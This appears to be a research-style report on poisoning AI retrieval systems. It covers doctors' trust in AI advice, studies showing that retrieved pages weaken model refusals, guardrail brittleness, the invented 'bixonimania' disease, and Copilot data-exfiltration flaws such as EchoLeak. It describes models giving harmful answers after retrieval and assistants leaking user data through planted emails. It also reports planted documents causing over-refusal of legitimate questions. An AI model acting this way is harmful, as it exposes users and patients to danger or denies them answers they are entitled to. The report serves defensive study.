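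Physicians whose own answer was wrong were also more likely to accept correct advice when it had a supporting citation (77%, compared with 34% without one). They therefore seem to have treated citations as evidence, which is reasonable when the sources are sound but risky when a poisoned document provides a supporting citation for a false claim. The exact figures are less certain, because the analysis grouped the model's answers by citation support, and the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The overall rate of resisting wrong advice, 64.6%, also had a margin of error from 51% to 78%.

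Experience provides some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a working product's should be, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

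Other trials are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical model from Google, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of the fabrications and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. AMIE also corrected itself when asked about its fabrications. A model might be less likely to correct a planted claim, since it could check its answer against the same false source.

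*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the assessments. But the researchers didn't deliberately give the doctors wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have rejected it.

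Most of these experiments used either a model's ordinary mistakes or errors that researchers had written into its advice. They measured ratings or diagnoses, and few followed what happened to patients. Planted documents could be more persuasive than ordinary mistakes because they provide a source that supports the claim, or less persuasive if doctors know the claim is false. Doctors are less likely to recognise a false claim about an unfamiliar condition, and some researchers cited the invented illness bixonimania in their own work.

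### Measures that might help readers

Li and Aral also tested several features that a search engine could add to its answers. The table shows how each feature affected trust across all nine questions and on the two closest to health.

| Feature | All questions | Adult vaccines | Universal healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference links | Higher | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Coloured highlighting of the model's certainty | Lower | Lower | Lower |
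| Explanation of how AI search works | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Poor ratings from other users, compared with good ones | Lower | Lower | No significant effect |

The highlighting marked passages in which the model had low confidence, and in some versions also those in which it had high confidence. Trust fell in both cases, but less when high-confidence passages were also marked. According to the paper's abstract, showing either high or low confidence had this effect, but no version marked only high-confidence passages.

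Readers need to trust wrong answers less than right ones. A warning that lowers trust in both equally is not necessarily an improvement, because it could lead some readers to ignore good advice. The explanation was Google's own text and contained little warning. It described AI search as using high-quality web results to reduce errors, and it made people with less education more willing to share the answers.

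Explaining individual AI recommendations hasn't reliably helped doctors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

Labelling answers as AI-generated has had mixed results. Li and Aral's participants trusted identical text less when it carried an AI label than when it appeared as ordinary search results, although the result's statistical significance changed in one robustness check. Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly had little effect, but the doctor label raised trust in accurate AI answers, though not in inaccurate ones.

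*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whether or not it was labeled as AI advice. An AI label also can't help anyone pick out a poisoned answer, because every answer from the assistant would carry the same label.

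Showing disagreement between sources is more promising in principle. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, inconsistencies within an explanation were among the cues that affected how much people relied on an answer. A system could create a similar cue by showing that two guidelines contradict the planted ibuprofen page. It would have had genuine evidence to show for many of Sung and colleagues' queries. But noticing that an answer contradicts itself is easier than deciding which of two medical sources to believe, so the result may not apply to patients.

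*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests two other measures: giving physicians a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial began in January 2026 with a planned enrolment of 50 physicians, and its registry entry lists it as still recruiting. If a confidence signal is based on the model's confidence in its answer, it could mislead doctors when a poisoned document has raised that confidence in a false claim.

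Readers may also need help after an operator removes a poisoned document, because copies and screenshots of the old answer can keep circulating. Peng and Feng propose that systems record when they generated an answer, when they retrieved its sources, and what later changed and why. A patient who had saved the false advice about ibuprofen could then learn that the assistant had withdrawn it, but only by going back to check.

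## Experiments on whether retrieved text weakens refusals

A jailbreak through retrieval can mean two things. A user who wants forbidden content, such as help writing malware, may get it more easily because the assistant looks things up. Or a user who asks an ordinary question may receive harmful content because someone else planted a document. This second user is in much the same position as the simulated patients who received unsafe medical recommendations.

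Nearly all the experiments test users who want forbidden content, and most involve no planted documents. *SafeSearch* (2025) comes closer to testing the case of an innocent user, with 300 test cases in which search results are unreliable, for example because they contain misinformation or injected instructions. Search agents, models that decide for themselves what to look up, were highly vulnerable, and reminder prompts gave them limited protection. But the cases cover five types of risk, so they don't separately measure how often models dropped a refusal. Developers' figures on indirect prompt injection don't measure this separately either.

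The 2024 study *Pandora* applied the phrase "retrieval augmented generation poisoning" to jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues class its method as an attack that starts with harmful material in the corpus.

### Safe models with safe documents

Retrieval can weaken refusals even when nobody has tampered with the corpus. In the Bloomberg study *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to label the answers safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

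The researchers also had two models check whether the retrieved paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
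| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents were much more damaging, but only 5.3% of the questions retrieved any. Llama 3 8B's overall rate is therefore made up mostly of answers based on safe documents:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Perfect screening of the corpus would have lowered the rate only to about 7.9%. An operator who sees more unsafe answers after adding retrieval can't conclude that someone has poisoned the documents.

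The last column of the table doesn't isolate the effect poisoning would have, either. Most of the unsafe documents were about malware, so both the questions and the documents in that column differ from those in the other columns.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, as when it drew on a text about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests on which developers train models to refuse, so the model's response favours helpfulness.

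The experiment doesn't fully test that explanation, because the prompts with documents also contained different instructions from the prompts without them. Either the documents or the instructions could have weakened the refusals. Using fewer documents helped, but even one noticeably changed the models' behaviour.

The "unsafe" category is also broad. It includes tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law, so 9.2% isn't the rate at which Llama gave dangerous instructions. A model can also have a low unsafe rate because it uses the documents poorly. Gemma 7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, but it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often because it failed to find the answer.

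Retrieval made some attacks less effective. Optimised jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B without documents mostly failed once the researchers added documents. Safety tests on the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the safety of the finished system.

### Agents with access to the web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five models without retrieval, with retrieval from Wikipedia, and with retrieval from the open web. Averaged across the models, the published refusal rates on one set of harmful requests were 97% without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% or 83% with the web, depending on the agent software. On a harder set, the averages were 84% without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia, and 61% or 60% with the web.

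On these requests, the open web was hardly worse than Wikipedia, although the paper emphasises the open web as a particular danger. Most of the decrease in refusals came with the first retrieved document, and a more accurate search didn't restore them.

Yu and colleagues also write that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without retrieval. Some of their tests of social bias support this, but on both sets of harmful requests, the uncensored version of each model refused less often than any agent built on the ordinary version.

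Whether an agent can choose not to search affects how often it gives harmful answers. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that always received search results with models that decided for themselves whether to search. It is a separate study from the one on unreliable results, which has the same title. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 313 requests.

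| Model | No search | Search every time | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The largest Qwen model was no more harmful as an agent than on its own, an exception to the paper's general statement that search agents are more harmful than their base models. Training meant only to improve the 7B agent's answers to factual questions raised its rate from 27.3% to 36.3%. After this training, the agent also searched more often, and more of its searches were unsafe.

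Studies of more specialised agents have found similar results. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) found that models produced more dangerous output when they worked as agents writing long research reports than when they worked alone. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with their underlying models and found that several large rises in attack success coincided with fewer explicit refusals. But better performance doesn't have to reduce safety, since one agent, STELLA, gained 14 percentage points on a test of scientific knowledge with no change in attack success.

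### Pages that warn against the request

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether a page that argues against a harmful request makes a model more likely to refuse it, as would be expected if harmful answers came mainly from harmful pages. They used 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests, and rated each page from 1, if it opposed the requested behaviour, to 5, if it directly enabled it. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

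Across eight open models, the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched one. Even pages that opposed the behaviour raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. In one case, a page for fire wardens about evacuation and incident reporting led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

Nawal and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase in harmful compliance. The figure is the increase in an average score, not in the number of harmful answers. The percentage has little meaning because the scale starts at 1. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would give an increase of 56%. The increase was statistically reliable for five of the eight models, and for one model the score fell slightly.

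These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a hostile page could raise the score. Pages that directly enabled the behaviour raised the average to 2.91, which is 1.11 points above the level without a page. Pages that opposed it also raised the average, by 0.45 points, or about two-fifths as much. The remaining three-fifths might depend on what the page advises, although the two groups of pages could also differ in length, authority or other respects. None of the pages was planted to manipulate a model, and a page written for that purpose might have a larger effect.

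A page's relevance mattered more than whether it supported or opposed the behaviour. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page leads the model to draw on related knowledge it already has. Harmful details in the answers were often missing from the opposing pages, and when the researchers masked words specific to the subject, the models refused again. Unrelated pages might also have given the models an easy reason not to answer, as seems to have happened with Gemma in An and colleagues' experiment.

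If the details come from the model and not the retrieved page, public access to the page doesn't excuse the assistant's answer. Removing the page from the corpus wouldn't remove the model's knowledge, and another relevant page could lead the model to reveal it again.

The effect was much smaller in some closed models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, from levels close to the minimum. They raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 0.22 points and those of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61. These results exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

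### Deciding to fetch a page

An agent that eventually refuses a request may already have acted on it. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy measured how often models fetched a page for a harmful request. The closed models they tested, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 (all released in 2025), fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of requests for a harmless summary of the same page.

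Seven open models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of harmful requests. In about a third of these fetches, the model also wrote a refusal. Calling a tool while refusing matters little when the tool only reads a page, but it would matter if the tool sent a message or made a payment.

When the open models did fetch a page, 74.5% of their answers were harmful on average. The page may not have caused all of these harmful answers, because a model is probably more likely to fetch a page for a request it would fulfil anyway. Models also gave harmful answers without fetching the page. Mistral 7B fetched it for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but 67.2% of all its answers were harmful, mostly from what it had learned in training.

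### What the safeguards don't see

Developers train models to refuse largely on harmful requests that appear alone in the user's message. An agent receives the same request along with pages of text, descriptions of its tools and instructions to find and summarise information. Researchers don't yet agree on which of these additions weakens refusals most. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) investigates this using internal signals that track a model's tendency to refuse. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments with web pages, how the model received a page had a small effect on the average score, which was 2.47 when the page was part of the prompt, 2.66 when the model fetched it in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when the model had fetched it before receiving the request.

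Many operators also use a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks unsafe messages. A guardrail that reads only the user's message can stop someone who asks openly for malware, but it can't protect an innocent user from a planted document, because the user's question isn't suspicious and the document enters the prompt after the check.

A second filter on the final answer covers part of this gap. According to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, guardrails in Amazon's Bedrock service check the user's input and the model's response but not the retrieved references. The response filter might still catch harmful instructions copied from a document, but it would be less likely to catch a planted falsehood written in ordinary medical language.

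### Filters that read the documents too

Showing the filter the retrieved text, the obvious remedy, can make its verdicts worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filter models on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The added text changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts.

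The researchers then tried 1,569 harmless questions that filters tend to block by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time only a third of the changes were from right to wrong, so the filters raised fewer false alarms. Harmless reference text seems to push filters towards a verdict of "safe" whatever the question is. That makes them less likely to block a nurse's alarming but legitimate question, but also less likely to block a harmful one.

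Filters that check answers were unstable too, changing 8.4% of their verdicts when given the documents. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved text reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five filters that checked questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 at several points in their web-page experiments. When given only the page, it flagged 39.4% of pages that directly enabled the harmful behaviour and 18.8% of pages that opposed it. Screening pages this way would let through most of those that enable the behaviour and block nearly a fifth of those that oppose it.

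The filter did much better when it read the request and the page together, stopping 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the same pages, it stopped only 35%, which shows that it had been responding mainly to the request. The 35% figure is more relevant to innocent users, because their requests contain nothing harmful for the filter to detect.

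A filter that checked the answers caught most harmful output, leaving 5.1% of answers harmful with retrieval and 3.6% without. It also wrongly blocked 21% to 25% of acceptable answers. All of the test requests were harmful, so some of these blocked answers may have been refusals. This false-positive rate would be intolerable in a general assistant, but the rate for ordinary questions could be much lower.

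### Retraining the agent

Filters did little to reduce harmful answers from the search agents in Zhan and colleagues' study. The 7B agent trained for factual accuracy gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the 313 requests. Blocking unsafe searches lowered the rate to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents instead lowered it to 35.2%. This fits An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can still lead to unsafe answers.

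Retraining worked far better. Zhan and colleagues trained the agent on a mixture of factual questions and harmful requests, and rewarded correct answers, safe and helpful responses, and safe searches. The share of harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 0.2%. On a tougher set of requests disguised with jailbreak techniques, it fell from 87.3% to 1.9%. The smaller 3B agent improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

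Part of the improvement came from searching less. The 7B agent searched in response to 68.6% of the 313 harmful requests before this safety training and only 4.9% afterwards. Its score on a set of ordinary trivia questions stayed at 54.9%, but this is a weak test for false refusals because few trivia questions sound dangerous. The agents searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less harmful material than the open web.

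### Documents that cause refusals

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse too often. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested harmless questions with mixtures of harmless and harmful documents. Llama 3 8B refused more often as the share of harmful documents grew. Going from three documents to seven, with the same mixture, increased refusals by roughly 20% to 25%. A Qwen model was much less affected.

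An attacker can exploit this tendency. Xu and colleagues' survey includes several attacks that plant documents to stop a system from answering legitimate questions. A pharmacist trying to prevent an overdose could ask which dose of a painkiller is dangerous and get a refusal instead of the warning in the hospital's guideline.

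## The invented disease that chatbots reported as real

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition, bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. She published false information about it on the open web and then questioned ordinary commercial chatbots. Within a month, two of them were describing it as real. In nearly all the other experiments so far, researchers put the false or harmful text into the corpus or the prompt themselves.

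The dates suggest that the chatbots' first answers came from live web search, although many accounts attribute them to training. If so, this was a case of retrieval poisoning in consumer products.

### What the team published

Osmanovic Thunström teaches students of medicine and psychology, and noticed that few of them knew where a language model's information comes from. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted an example that let students trace how a loose mention of a condition became a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers. N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that the experiment wasn't meant simply to mock AI, because people have forgotten to be sceptical of information that comes so easily.

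She consulted an ethics adviser and chose a condition that wasn't life-threatening, according to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026). She also spoke to physicians and patients. The name gave any doctor reason to be suspicious, since "mania" is a psychiatric term that wouldn't be used for an eye condition.

The team published two blog posts, followed by two papers on the preprint server Preprints.org. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), contains many deliberate signs that it is fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The acknowledgements include thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. According to the results section, the reported accuracy of 92% is impressive because "this entire paper is made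 up".

Anyone who read the whole paper would notice these jokes, but nearly all of them come after the abstract. The abstract describes, in ordinary academic language, a disorder that affects about one person in 90,000. Its clearest error is giving blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. A chatbot that retrieved only a few chunks of the paper could have received the abstract and none of the jokes. ThePrint described chatbots as ignoring glaring red flags, which assumes that they had the passages containing those flags.

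Bixonimania was a low-risk choice of disease, but it could still have caused harm. The paper states that doctors often confuse it with conjunctivitis, a real condition that can be infectious. A reader who believed this might have bought blue-light glasses and left an infection untreated.

### Testing the explanation against the dates

*Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, and most later accounts draw on that report. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the chatbots' 2024 answers. Microsoft Bing's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms might mean they had it. According to ThePrint, Gemini also advised seeing an ophthalmologist, and the AI search engine Perplexity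 put its prevalence at one in 90,000.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team publishes the blog posts |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 15 April 2024 | Preprints.org receives the first paper |
| 26 April 2024 | The first paper goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second paper goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article citing the second paper |
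| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second paper |

In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann writes that models began to discuss the disease within weeks of the team uploading the fake studies, but that can't be right for Copilot and Gemini. The server's record for the paper by the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) shows that it arrived two days after those chatbots had answered and wasn't approved until 25 April. The blog posts were already public, and the paper's reference list includes a post on the blogging site Medium, accessed on 30 March.

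The academic format of the preprints can't have influenced chatbot answers that came before them. This also weakens a popular explanation for why the chatbots reported the disease as real, which is that models accept false medical claims more readily in clinical formats. ThePrint connects the case to this finding by Omar and colleagues.

The blog posts had been online for 29 days when Copilot and Gemini answered. If the answers came from training, a crawler must have copied the posts and the developers must have added them to a dataset, trained a model on it and released the result, which normally takes months. A search engine can index a new page within days, and Copilot was part of one. Live search is therefore the likelier explanation for the first answers, though this is inferred from timing, not from records of what the chatbots retrieved.

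Osmanovic Thunström puts more weight on training, especially on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2007 and whose collection developers use to train models. She had expected some human filter to keep out a few blog posts and preprints, and was surprised to find none. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the false information to training data, and to the way models generate responses. But if the chatbots found the posts by searching, the posts never had to pass a filter on training data, and the first answers are not evidence of how well such filters work.

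Both explanations could be true. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet, and a model trained in 2025 could have learned about bixonimania from the posts and papers. Asking the same model with search turned off would help distinguish the two explanations and show whether deleting the pages is enough to correct the error.

The source of Perplexity's answer is harder to identify. Its figure of one in 90,000 matches the first paper's abstract, but ThePrint dates the answer to mid-April, before that paper was online. One of the blog posts, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may have given the same figure. Either way, Perplexity is unlikely to have produced this number by chance, so its answer is better evidence of copying than Copilot's. A model could call almost any unfamiliar disease intriguing and relatively rare without having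 found any document about it.

### Symptoms, names and existence

A chatbot's answer depended heavily on the question. Osmanovic Thunström first described only symptoms, such as red or pink eyelids, and got suggestions of conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses, and even then other conditions came first. N1's opening claim that AI will prescribe therapy for the disease "without hesitation" doesn't fit this description.

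Most patients with sore eyes would start by asking about their symptoms, which matches thousands of genuine pages on real eye conditions and only a handful of planted ones. A question that names bixonimania matches only the planted pages and presupposes that the disease exists. Some of the answers in *Nature*'s report came from questions that named the disease. Others, as Smithsonian magazine notes, came from questions about eyelid colouring caused by blue light, which nearly define the disease without naming it. If the user mentioned blue light first, Gemini's mention of it isn't good evidence that it had found the blog posts.

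Few people outside the team are likely to have asked about bixonimania by name in 2024, because they would first have had to find one of the planted pages or reach the name through a long conversation with a chatbot.

Chatbots gave inconsistent answers about whether the disease was real. Tangermann reports that in March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it answered that the disease was real. ThePrint also found that the same tool could give contradictory answers depending on how the question was framed. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT's answer changed within days.

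This inconsistency makes single quotations hard to interpret. The team has published no sampling plan, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the experiment. Suppose that a chatbot describes the disease as real in only 5% of its answers and a researcher asks 20 times. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one quotable mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The published quotations would look the same whether the chatbots were wrong in 5% of their answers or in 95%.

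The experiment also had no control, such as a second invented disease with an equally odd name but no web pages. If Copilot had also called that disease intriguing and relatively rare, its answer about bixonimania would reflect a tendency to accept whatever the user asks about, not the influence of the blog posts.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a stranger's pages can reach the answers of commercial products, a step that laboratory studies usually assume. Osmanovic Thunström had no access to any company's systems and, by her own account, made little effort to publicize the disease, yet Perplexity and probably Gemini repeated what her team had written. None of the published accounts describes anyone who acted on the advice, so the experiment is not evidence of harm to patients.

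### When every document is planted

Bixonimania was harder to counter than most false medical claims because there were no accurate pages about it in 2024. Doctors don't write pages to deny a disease that nobody has heard of. A planted page about ibuprofen, by contrast, competes with guidelines, leaflets and pharmacists' websites, and Amirshahi and colleagues found that even one helpful document can restore some of a model's accuracy.

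When the only pages containing a word are planted ones, they can rank at the top of the results without any skill from the attacker. Many safeguards also fail when there are no genuine pages to find. A system can't show readers that two sources disagree if all its sources come from the same person, and a reranker can't promote a genuine page that doesn't exist. The model should report that it found no reliable information, but models often fail to do this when given a page that looks relevant.

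An operator could tell an assistant not to answer whenever the evidence is sparse, recent and from a single group. That would have kept chatbots from presenting bixonimania as real, but it would also block early reports of real problems. The first account of a rare side effect may be one preprint from one hospital, and a doctor might urgently need to see it. A less drastic option would be to tell users how thin the evidence is. Some chatbots came close to this in March 2026 by describing bixonimania as "not widely recognized", though a patient could easily take that to mean a real disease that doctors tend to miss.

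Another fictional illness, "Kyloren syndrome", came from a parody of a scientific paper about mitochondria. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT's search recognised the satire, and contrasts this with a mistake by Google. Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft gave no error rates for their AI search results when asked. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether such mistakes are rare or common.

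### From a preprint to a medical journal

In November 2024 the false claim appeared in a more respectable source, the journal *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes (periorbital melanosis). They found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing screen time, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second fake paper.

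That paper's title ends with the words "an r-BS design", so the researchers probably hadn't read it closely. It isn't known whether they found it themselves or through a chatbot. The false claim fitted their real result, which may have made it easier to accept.

The claim also reached PubMed Central, because the genuine study that contained it was published in *Cureus*. A medical assistant could have retrieved it by searching full articles, but not by searching only abstracts, because the study's abstract doesn't mention bixonimania.

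Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. One answer from March 2026 is consistent with this. It called bixonimania a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis", which is close to the wording in *Cureus*. The word "melanosis" doesn't appear in the titles of the fake papers or the abstract of the first, but the term is common in dermatology, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

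*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it, following an enquiry from *Nature*. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors had lost confidence in the work because three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. Their measurements of 250 patients didn't depend on bixonimania, but the editors had reason to doubt the rest of the work because the authors apparently hadn't checked a reference. The experiment most clearly harmed other researchers, although the ethics advice had concentrated on patients.

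Preprints.org has since removed both papers. It withdrew the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, three days after *Nature*'s report, citing fabricated content. The paper had been online for 23 months.

By then, most of the information on the web about bixonimania identified it as a hoax. It has its own Wikipedia page, and a search for the name brings up news articles explaining the hoax. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after *Nature*'s report. A correct answer from a late-2026 model therefore doesn't show that the model has become less likely to repeat false medical claims, because it may have found the news coverage. Testing that would take a new invented disease, and this time the researchers would need to count the answers, include a control and decide in advance when to take the pages down.

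## Security flaws and misuse found in deployed assistants

The bixonimania posts reached commercial chatbots because a researcher put them online as an experiment. Most other evidence about real products comes from security companies that test assistants or scan emails and web pages for planted instructions. It falls into three grades:

- **Flaw shown by researchers:** someone demonstrated that an attack works on a real product, normally with test accounts and test data.
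- **Attempt in the wild:** someone planted text to influence other people's assistants, whether or not it worked.
- **Confirmed victim:** records identify a person whose data an attacker took, who followed planted advice, or who came to harm through an answer the model should have refused.

News reports often fail to distinguish flaws shown by researchers from real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered a set of findings called ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims. But the "hackers" were researchers at the security company Cato Networks, who knew of no real attacks, and Microsoft had repaired the flaws before the researchers published them.

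### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office software, can search a worker's emails and files before it answers. In June 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending the worker an email. The worker didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

An inbox is an unusually easy corpus to poison because anyone who knows the address can add a document to it. Laboratory studies assume that attackers have this access, which is realistic for email.

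The data at risk included chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint documents, and Teams conversations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told the publication that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed, but that there was no evidence of anyone targeting a customer.

Copilot had protections meant to let users reach only their own files. These didn't stop EchoLeak, which made the assistant misuse access it already had.

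The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim found the flaw in January and contacted Microsoft, which tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss considered five months very long for such a flaw, and attributed this partly to the time Microsoft needed to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Aim withheld its research until the repair was complete. Microsoft thanked Aim and said that customers had not been affected and did not need to do anything.

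Gruss also told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he were introducing AI agents at a company. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since Aim was selling protection to companies that used such agents. His technical explanation, that the model processes trusted instructions and untrusted text together, is better supported because it matches David C's.

The official record supports the account of the flaw but contains little information about harm. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the entry from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that an attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, and the database's score is based on neither assumption. Both scores rate what an attacker could do and are not evidence that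 anyone exploited the flaw.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" in the record's field for known exploitation. In CISA's scheme, this means there was no evidence of active attacks and no public demonstration code. The agency made the entry on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure, so it can't reflect a long investigation.

The same page also gives an automated forecast from November 2026, 17 months after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak. It puts the chance of someone exploiting the flaw within 30 days at about 7%, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. That figure is easy to misread. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so, unlike with software that customers install, no unrepaired copies remain for anyone to attack.

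### Copilot and Grok in August 2026

In August 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in two more assistants within a few days. One flaw, CoSnitch, affected the consumer version of Copilot, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a government security alert. Researchers showed that an attacker could take data from services the user had connected to Copilot if the user clicked a specially prepared link.

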